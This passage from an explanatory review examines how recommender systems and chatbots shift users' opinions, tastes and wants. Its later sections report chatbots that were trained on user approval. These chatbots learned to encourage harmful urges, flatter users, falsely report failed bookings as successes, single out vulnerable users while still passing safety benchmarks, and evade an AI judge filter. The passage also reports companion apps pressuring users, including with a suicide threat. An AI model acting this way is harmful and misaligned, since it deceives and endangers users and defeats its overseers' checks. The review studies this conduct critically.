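The researchers assigned the feeds at random and surveyed both groups over the same weeks, so this is good evidence that the feed changed users' opinions on current issues. The shift seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test differences by party reliably.

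Gauthier and colleagues then looked for a mechanism by using a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one was about 20% more likely to show a conservative post and 3% more likely to show a liberal one. It showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations.

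Using the algorithm also changed whom people followed. Those who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, while the researchers detected no change in whether they followed liberal accounts. Because of these new follows, after seven weeks their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, a difference the researchers did not find at the start of the study. Switching the algorithm off did not lead people to unfollow the accounts it had introduced them to.

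This is a plausible way for an effect to outlast the algorithm that caused it, but the feed comparison relies on the few hundred people who ran the extension. The experiment also did not randomize whom people followed, so its results don't show how much of the change in opinion came from the new accounts and how much came directly from posts the algorithm added.

### The null results on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

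Larger experiments had found no such effects. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The study included more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram, according to the journalist Mathew Ingram. People spent much less time on the platforms, and their feeds changed substantially. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. Yet polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a podcast with Guess, covers two related experiments. Showing people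 fewer posts from like-minded sources, or fewer reshared posts, did not change their political attitudes either.

An experiment that switches off an algorithm can miss effects that occurred before the experiment began. Suppose users have spent five years on an algorithmic feed and their opinions changed during the first year. An experiment that now removes the feed for some of them compares two groups whose opinions have already changed. If those opinions last, or if the accounts people followed while using the feed keep reinforcing them, both groups will answer alike and the estimated effect will be zero. The experiment correctly measures the effect of removing the algorithm now, but it doesn't measure how the algorithm changed opinions earlier.

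The X results fit this account well. In the table, the three groups that had used the algorithm have similar results, and the group that stayed on the chronological feed differs from them. Gauthier and colleagues also cite studies in which people quit Facebook, which removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm. Quitting in 2018 reduced political polarization, and quitting around the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the second result did not meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

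But the contrast between switching on and switching off could also come from differences between the people in the two groups. Participants had chosen their original feed, and staying on the chronological one took an active choice. Those who had done so were older and more educated, and more of them used X for serious news. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences did not remove the contrast. Unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still make some people both choose the chronological feed and react more strongly to a new one.

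The platforms also differ. X is unusually political and its algorithm favored one side, whereas a feed that amplified both sides might not change average opinion. The X and Meta experiments both found no effect on polarization. Their results differ on other attitudes, perhaps because views on a current investigation or war change more easily than the attitudes that Meta's academic partners tracked. An experiment that switched the algorithm on for new Facebook users would help decide between these explanations.

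*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an interface that imitated YouTube. The experiments added slanted recommendations instead of removing an algorithm, so a late switch cannot explain the limited effects they found. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before the survey. The results are good evidence that one short session of partisan recommendations does little to most people's politics, but weak evidence about the effects of a year of exposure.

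Another YouTube study, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024), examines what the algorithm shows people rather than what they come to believe. It reports that someone who blindly followed the recommendations would probably see less radical material than users typically watch. If so, much of the demand for radical videos comes from the viewers. That demand could still have an earlier source, including recommendations from years before, which comparing what users and bots watch cannot trace.

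### Watching different titles with the same taste

In opinion surveys, everyone answers the same questions, but entertainment companies mostly record what people choose, and choices can change while tastes stay the same. Someone who has never heard of a film, for example, cannot choose it. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment on the film site MovieLens in which showing people a film made them more likely to watch it, and recommending it doubled this effect. Much of the influence came from information, which can lead a viewer to a film that suits the taste she already has.

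*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during that time. With the improved version, people watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles, and their viewing moved from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles.

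Netflix users who got better recommendations also finished more titles and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But the share of titles that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly, as did the share that people watched for at least 30 minutes. This is probably because better recommendations led people to play extra titles, and people tend to like their later picks less. When the researchers accounted for this, they could not tell whether the extra titles were better or worse matches.

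The experiment therefore shows a change in consumption without a clear change in how much people liked what they watched. It doesn't test whether tastes changed, because the two groups rated different titles. Testing that would require showing both groups the same films after the 60 days and comparing their ratings.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a recommendation from the user's own preference for the title. They fitted a model to the viewing of two million US Netflix subscribers. In the model, a title's appeal to a user on a given day is the user's own preference for it, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. They tested the model with a five-week experiment that randomly made some categories of title more prominent, with about a million users in each of eight versions. The model's predictions of which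 titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with actual switching.

The researchers then compared the chance that a user watches a title Netflix has recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference existed before any recommendation, since Netflix recommends titles to people already inclined to watch them. Another 42% arose because those people respond more strongly to the recommendation than the average user would. The remaining 7% was the effect the recommendation would have on an average user. By the model's estimate, recommending the most popular titles to everyone would cut engagement by 12%, and returning to the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would cut it by 4%.

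These figures suggest that Netflix's recommender works mainly by finding people who will like a title. However, the model infers each user's preferences from everything they have watched, including titles Netflix recommended earlier. If last month's recommendations gave someone a taste for Korean dramas, the model treats that taste as an existing preference. It separates the effect of today's recommendation from the effect of today's preferences, but it can't show what those preferences would have been without years of recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues avoid precise claims about whether users are better off, because different mechanisms could change choices in the same way but affect welfare differently.

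### Ratings that drift toward the prediction

Some laboratory experiments hold the item fixed and measure how people rate it. Many services display a predicted rating, such as "we think you'll give this 4.5 stars", which can act as an anchor, pulling later judgments toward it. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) tested for this effect by having people rate television programs immediately after watching them.

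In one of the experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some saw an invented prediction of 1.5 stars and others one of 4.5, presented as the system's estimate of their own rating. Those who saw the low number before watching gave the episode 2.78 stars on average, those who saw the high number gave it 3.48, and those who saw no prediction gave it 3.22. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap between the low and high groups shrank from 0.70 stars to a statistically insignificant 0.25.

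Some participants saw the prediction only after the episode had ended, and the effect was about the same, with averages of 2.88 and 3.43 stars. Since they had already finished watching, the prediction must have changed how they judged or reported the episode, not how much they enjoyed watching it. The same may be true when the prediction comes first, though it could then also affect the viewing itself.

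Later experiments support the view that the numerical rating causes the bias. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2021) found no detectable bias when people saw only a list of recommended items, but the bias returned when the list included numerical ratings. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius et al., 2019) tested seven ways of displaying ratings and found that none completely removed the bias. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* found that randomly assigned recommendations also changed how much people would pay for digital songs.

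Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Viewers who saw no prediction gave the sitcom episode an average rating of 3.22, so a forecast of 4.5 would have missed by 1.28 stars. Viewers who saw that forecast gave the episode 3.48 on average, so the forecast reduced its own error to 1.02 stars by raising their ratings. If engineers train the next version on those ratings, the training data will overstate how much people like the episode.

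### How large the shifts are

The best estimate of the shift in political opinion is the 0.12 standard deviations found on X. If answers follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. On the question about the Trump investigations, it means roughly one more person in 18 calling them unacceptable. The effect is modest, but it took only seven weeks, and the study doesn't show whether it would grow, level off or fade over several years. Gauthier and colleagues recruited only people who used X at least several times a month, so occasional users would probably shift less.

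Anchoring produced a much bigger difference, 0.70 stars on a five-star scale, but this compared ratings given after two extreme, invented predictions, and people gave them within minutes of seeing the predictions. The experiments don't establish that anyone's liking for the program changed, or that the difference would have lasted a week.

The evidence is thinnest for lasting changes in taste. The laboratory gain of 0.2 points per exposure cannot continue for long, since 30 exposures at that rate would move someone from one end of the 7-point scale to the other. The mere-exposure rule allows for this, because each exposure closes a fraction of the remaining gap, so the gains shrink. These experiments did not measure how much a year of playlists changes what a listener enjoys, and the Netflix results do not settle the question.

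### Whether engagement selected the shifts

To conclude that a recommender's optimizer favored a shift in taste or opinion because it raises engagement, researchers need to show that the shift happened, that the people who shifted then used the service more, and that this increased use is why the system kept the behavior that shifted them.

Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in X's algorithmic feed had far more likes, reposts and comments than those in the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithm used X more, and their opinions also changed. But the study doesn't show that the change in opinion caused the increase in use. The simplest explanation is that engaging posts kept people reading while conservative posts influenced their views. The preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, might also matter, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since an earlier study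 that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that the algorithm already favored right-wing content in 2016, years before Musk bought the company.

Netflix trains its recommender on plays and thumbs ratings because they predict whether subscribers will stay. This may give Netflix a reason to favor changes in taste that keep people subscribed. The 60-day experiment neither measured such changes nor tested whether they affect who stays.

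*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that tracked how both the users and the algorithm reacted. It studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities told people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

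Luo and colleagues attribute this to how the recommender learns. In their account, it had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. When these users engaged with the campaign, the system updated on their responses and put more related videos in their later feeds, even though the campaign's purpose was to get them off the platform.

The researchers think that this selection for engagement favored a taste users already had. Mere exposure could produce similar data, since a user who comes to like celebrity videos by seeing them also watches more of them afterward. Engagement records alone can't fully distinguish an existing taste that users discover from a new one. A direct test would randomly assign people to two recommenders that differ only in whether their training counts engagement months ahead, and later ask both groups to rate the same unfamiliar items.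 If the longer horizon produced larger changes in taste, and those changes led people to use the service more, that would be good reason to think that training for engagement had selected for those changes.

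## Wanting more while liking less

Wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems, and some influences raise wanting without changing liking. A service can therefore gain return visits without giving anyone more pleasure. This makes return visits an imperfect sign of satisfaction, though companies often treat them as one because people usually go back to what they enjoy.

### Two systems in the brain

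Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can judge from a rat's face how much it likes a taste. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) recounts experiments that used this measure to test whether the brain chemical dopamine produces pleasure, as most scientists at the time thought. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in key reward areas never chose to eat or drink. Yet when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats showed the normal signs of enjoying it. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no more pleasure in eating it.

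In people, too, suppressing dopamine reduces how much they say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Some patients also crave their medication and take far more than prescribed, although they don't like it more than other patients do.

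According to Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive, so they want the drug more, and this wanting can stay high for years after they quit. Liking doesn't have to fall as wanting grows. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder increasingly wanted alcohol, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

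Robinson and Berridge originally developed the theory to explain drug addiction. They now think it also explains some behavioral addictions, since brain scans of compulsive gamblers show similarly strong reactions to gambling cues. This evidence is weaker than the drug research, and it doesn't show that ordinary phone use changes the brain in this way. Other researchers explain addiction mainly by relief from withdrawal or by automatic habit, but these could also bring people back to a service they enjoy no more than before.

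### Cues and unpredictable rewards

Dopamine neurons often respond more strongly to a cue that predicts a reward than to the reward itself, so a cue can trigger wanting before there is anything to enjoy. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, but their craving rises near landing, when they will soon be able to smoke.

Wanting can even occur without any noticeable pleasure. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They reported that both buttons were worthless and that they had pressed them equally often, but they had actually pressed the cocaine button more.

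A cue can become more attractive when the reward it signals is uncertain. Rats are more attracted to a cue when food follows it half the time than when food always follows it. A phone notification that only sometimes brings good news is a similar cue, but the rat experiments can't show how strongly the effect applies to phones.

Some direct evidence comes from social media. *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* measured how strongly people reacted to the logos of social networking sites. Those who reacted more strongly checked the sites more often and reported more wanting (a correlation of 0.21 in each case), but did not report significantly more liking. Their reactions did not predict how much time they spent on the sites. Liking explained 5.3% of the variation in time spent, and wanting explained a further 2.1%. So cues may be more closely linked to how often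 people visit than to how long they stay, and enjoyment still matters. These correlations don't show that logos cause the wanting.

### What return visits leave out

A simple example shows why this is a problem for an optimizer. Suppose that the strength of someone's urge to open an app, $W$, is the sum of the enjoyment she expects, $L$, and the pull of cues and habit, $C$:

$$W = L + C$$

Ana has $L = 6$ and $C = 2$, while Ben has $L = 2$ and $C = 6$. Both have an urge of $L + C = 8$, so they open the app equally often and their records look the same. More data on their visits won't reveal the difference, because each visit reflects only the sum.

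Suppose engineers test two changes. Better posts raise $L$ by 1, and unpredictable notifications raise $C$ by 2. If the engineers keep whichever change brings more visits, they keep the notifications. They would do so even if the notifications annoyed people and lowered $L$ by 0.5, since the urge would still rise by 1.5.

Ratings would show that Ben enjoys the app less than Ana does. Another way to tell them apart is to have them choose in advance, when the cues are absent, how much to use the app. If Ben would pay for a tool that limits his use tomorrow, his visits overstate how much he wants the app on reflection.

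### Paying to be stopped

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) offered people such a choice. The paper defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today increases demand for it tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and installed an app on their phones to record screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day. The main analysis covers the 1,933 people who completed the study.

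To test for habit, the researchers randomly offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day, or 39%, less than the control group, which suggests they valued much of this time at less than $2.50 an hour. They still used the apps 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This lasting reduction suggests that use was partly habitual, because the effect should have ended with the payments if they had only made use more costly.

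To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% set limits tight enough to matter, and 78% still had such limits in the last weeks of the study. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although about half of this time moved to other apps on the phone. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

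The researchers then used a model of behavior to estimate how much use would fall if people had no self-control problems. The limits directly cut use by 22 minutes, but using less today also weakens tomorrow's habit, which reduces use further until it settles at a lower level. With this effect included, the estimated fall is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use. The model assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, so if they removed only some, the true share would be higher. The result also depends on simplifying assumptions about demand and how quickly habits fade.

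The estimate varies widely between people. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants had volunteered during the first months of the pandemic. The surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be on its own.

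The results are good evidence that people can use something more than they want to on reflection. They are weaker evidence that people crave something they no longer enjoy, because the experiment did not measure liking from moment to moment. The payments improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, but did not detectably change happiness or life satisfaction.

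Later work supports part of this picture. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting social media habits* (2025) reports a six-week field experiment with 269 people aged 13 to 17, who had been spending 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media. Small interruptions during each session reduced their daily activity by 31–36%, and the effects were largest among heavy users and those with low self-control. If a brief interruption is enough to stop people, they may not have strongly wanted much of that use. But interruptions also make enjoyable use less convenient, so not all of the use they prevented was necessarily unwanted.

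Other researchers object to the word "addiction". A 2025 paper by Anderson and Wood, summarized by Nature Asia (2025), found that Instagram users may overestimate how addicted they are, partly because the media describe frequent use as addiction. People who came to think of their use as addiction blamed themselves more. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people whether they are addicted, but it is a weaker objection to the experiment's main results, which rest on recorded use and on what people would give up for limits.

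### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether an AI can separate wanting from liking. It describes two randomized trials with UK adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it in a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

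The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship. At the warm end, it joked, expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user. At the cold end, it was formal and impersonal. They controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers $v$ that they added to the model's internal activity $h$ at one of its layers:

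$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how strongly the vector $v$ steers the model. The trials used five values, from −1 (most relationship-avoiding) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), and at 0 the model behaved as usual. To find $v$, the researchers took thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, and adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. They used a vector instead of written instructions, which are simpler, because users can talk a chatbot out of following instructions. In simulated attempts to change the chatbot's style, the steered model's behavior barely changed.

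As $\lambda$ increased, the steering also steadily raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Some of the effects may therefore come from flattery rather than warmth.

#### Liking

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions ($\lambda$ above 0) scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones ($\lambda$ below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between the two groups of chatbots.

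Only about half of this change came from the relationship-seeking AI becoming less appealing. Its appeal fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while the relationship-avoiding AI's appeal rose by 0.19 points per session. Even so, a company that compared the two after one conversation would overestimate the relationship-seeking AI's lasting appeal, and developers typically train chatbots on judgments of brief exchanges.

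#### Wanting

The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On average, people with a relationship-seeking AI scored 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and faster for the more relationship-seeking ones.

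Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting. Someone can be sad to leave a job without craving it, and the cocaine users kept pressing the button without reporting that they wanted anything. Most of the rise also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI, so they may have been responding to the end of a study that had given them a routine and paid them.

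Kirk and colleagues therefore used other measures too, including how inclined people were to seek AI companionship in future, which is closer to wanting. People with a relationship-seeking AI ended the month about 6 points more inclined to do so, after accounting for their intentions at the start. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The random assignment makes these results good evidence that repeated contact with the warmer chatbot increased this inclination.

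At the end, participants could also either finish immediately or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high in that trial as in the one where people talked to the AI only once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. Within the four-week trial, goodbyes were not significantly more common with relationship-seeking AI overall, partly because many people said goodbye to even the coldest version.

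Neither trial shows that people would use a warm chatbot more if left to themselves, because the researchers set the schedule.

#### One extra case in 23

To see whether wanting and liking separated within individuals, Kirk and colleagues estimated each person's trend in liking (how likeable and engaging they found the AI) and in separation distress. They then sorted people by the direction of the two trends:

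| Liking | Sadness at parting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

The researchers call the pattern in the 23% whose sadness rose while their liking fell "decoupled dependency". This name is not a diagnosis, and it is stronger than the method supports. The researchers grouped people only by the direction of change, so someone whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point is in the same group as someone who became deeply attached.

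Most of these cases would probably have occurred with a relationship-avoiding AI as well. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking AI instead, one more person showed the pattern. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of roughly 25% with the relationship-seeking AI and 21% with the relationship-avoiding one. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI, there was one extra case per 11 people, compared with those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding AI. Emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking AI are closer to how people use companion apps.

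Engagingness, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at a moderate setting, around $\lambda = 0.5$, and fell when the AI became more intense. A company that tuned its chatbot only for engagingness would therefore also produce the most attachment, even if it never measured attachment. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about $\lambda = 0.3$.

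#### No measurable benefit

People felt better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking AI than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups did not differ detectably in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimated differences were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, respectively, and the confidence intervals exclude differences larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

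The trial therefore found no harm from relationship-seeking AI on these measures either. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But those who discussed their emotions did about as well as people who had talked to the AI only once, so the researchers suggest that they missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed. The conversations were short and the participants were a sample of the general public, so the results provide little evidence about lonely people who spend hours a day with an AI companion.

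### How companion apps hold on to users

Commercial companions can pressure users as well as show them warmth. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. The companions' messages coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship. Some made unwanted sexual advances. When one user suggested breaking up, the companion replied with a threat of suicide.

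Such messages could bring people back without increasing liking or wanting. A user who returns because she feels guilty about abandoning her companion increases its number of return visits just as a happy user does.

The study shows that these tactics occur, but a sample of 16 people can't show how common they are. The researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and contacted people who had posted publicly about their experiences, so the sample may overrepresent unusual relationships. Chat records also don't show why a companion produced a message. The company might have designed it, training for engagement might have selected it, or the language model might have imitated the many human breakups in its training data.

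One small study suggests that findings from research chatbots may carry over to commercial ones. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, they saw it more as they saw their own companions. However, they may have brought expectations from those companions to the chatbot.

Authorities in Europe and the United States have so far acted mainly against social media. In 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (cited in Allcott and colleagues). In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The case was the first of thousands of social media addiction suits to reach trial. New York's 2024 SAFE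 for Kids Act prohibits platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to users under 18 without parental consent.

### When fading pleasure is normal

People can want something more while liking it less without anything being wrong. Couples who have been together for years often feel less excitement than they did at first, but would miss each other more. A violinist may find her thousandth hour of practice less fun than her first, yet be more determined to play.

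Kirk and colleagues accept that attachment can deepen healthily as novelty fades, but argue that a good relationship also brings growing understanding and real benefits, which their participants did not get. Participants' sense of being connected and understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and faster with the more relationship-seeking ones. Their psychological health did not improve.

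This reply is reasonable, but the trial lasted only four weeks. Few friendships would measurably reduce loneliness after 20 ten-minute conversations. Attachment grew during the trial without any apparent benefit, but a benefit might have appeared later.

The same difficulty affects habit. Allcott and colleagues point out that people may use a product more over time because they have learned to get more out of it. They suggest calling a feature addictive only if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. By this test, the violinist's practice is not addictive, since she pays for lessons that commit her to it. Many of the phone users, however, gave up money to be able to stop themselves.

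Offering companion users a similar tool for setting limits in advance would be more informative than asking how sad they feel on Fridays. But this test is reliable only if the product hasn't already changed the judgment behind their choice. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a relationship-seeking AI made people more inclined to plan on AI companionship in future. Someone affected in this way might turn down the limits, which would look like evidence that she didn't need them.

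## What training on user approval teaches a chatbot

In the companion trials, researchers set the chatbot's warmth by hand. Commercial chatbots get their manner largely from training, which at some companies includes users' ratings. A thumbs-up is easy to collect and comes from the person the chatbot is supposed to help. But it records only how a reply looked to that person at that moment, so a reply that merely seems good can get one too.

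### From a thumbs-up to a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then to imitate examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which each practice answer gets a score that serves as the reward. Users rate too few messages to supply all these scores, so developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would rate each answer.

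*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the heart reactions users gave to replies from Meta AI. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The researchers gathered a million replies, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get one. They then trained versions of a chatbot on a mix of rewards, weighting helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

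In a live test with real users and at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the 0.3 weight raised it by 28%. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the chatbot's tone became bubblier. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and too much training on hearts made the model keep adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since users seldom give hearts to refusals.

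### Five steps, repeated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users reward bad behavior. Experiments on real people would have been costly and perhaps unethical, so language models played the users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that Meta released in 2024. Each round of training had five steps:

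1. The current chatbot talks with simulated users, starting from thousands of written scenarios.
2. A model prompted to take the user's perspective rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is the average rating it would be expected to give, $r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$, where $p(k)$ is the probability it assigns to rating $k$. A longer conversation gets the average score of its replies.
3. The best-scoring sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes 10 of each.
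4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. It suits thumbs ratings because it doesn't need two competing answers to the same message.
5. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

The researchers continued until the ratings stopped rising. The method relies on chance variation between replies rather than searching for manipulative tactics. If a slightly softer warning happens to score better, the next round starts from softer warnings.

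### What the chatbot learned in four settings

| Setting | What earns a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking help | A booking that seems to go through, although the booking tool has failed | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of the booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after the user tries it | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
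| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Google's Gemma 2 models, which also date from 2024 and have up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

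The table mixes three behaviors that approval can reward. The first is telling users what they already think, which the chatbot does in the political setting and much of the therapy setting. The second is hiding a failure, as the booking chatbot does. The traveler still wants the same flight and would withdraw her thumbs-up at the airport, so her rating is wrong only because she doesn't know about the failure. Seeing the error message would protect her, but it wouldn't help someone who enjoys being agreed with. The third behavior is changing what a user wants, and that user might stand by her rating even if she knew everything.

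The induced shift that matters for Bob or Alice is a change in what a person wants. The advice setting comes closest to this, since its users arrive undecided and the chatbot makes them more likely to act. But the researchers built the better ratings that followed into the experiment, which they admit is unrealistic. They call what they found "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in preferences or values. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that training teaches a chatbot to flatter users and hide things from them than that it teaches a chatbot to change what they want.

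### Singling out 2% of users

Most people seeking help with an addiction probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group, who rewarded such encouragement, and a larger group, who gave sensible ratings. Background notes on each user described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

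Such a small group is enough if the chatbot can tell its members from other users. Suppose that encouraging an urge gains $g$ points with a vulnerable user and loses $l$ points with anyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that treats everyone alike raises its average score only if $0.02g > 0.98l$, so the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart can encourage the urge only in vulnerable users, so any gain raises its average score.

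The chatbot can also learn to target users from clues other than gullibility. When the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, it learned to exploit the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than before. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to identify vulnerable users from their later replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Half of the users in these follow-up tests were vulnerable, so the tests don't show that such weak clues would be enough if only 2% were.

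Targeting also keeps ordinary tests from detecting the problem. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

### Safety data and an AI judge

Mixing standard safety examples into every round of training did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which could leave a developer more confident in a chatbot that was about as harmful as before.

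Filtering worked better and often reduced harmful behavior, though unevenly. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. None of the four versions of this filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter missed much of this subtler steering, even though it had access to the failed booking and instructions to look for hidden errors. In therapy talk, it removed most of the blatantly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

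The simulated users limit what these results can establish. The booking tool always failed, and a small language model's idea of a user's rating may differ from a real one. Williams and colleagues argue that they need only a small minority of real users to give ratings like these, which is plausible, but their experiments can't show how often harm would occur in practice. They also cite a study with human evaluators, in which training on people's feedback taught models to convince the evaluators that wrong answers were right. On the other hand, both the chatbots and the training method were weak by today's standards. Training over ten turns instead of one or two was too unstable to increase the harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow influence.

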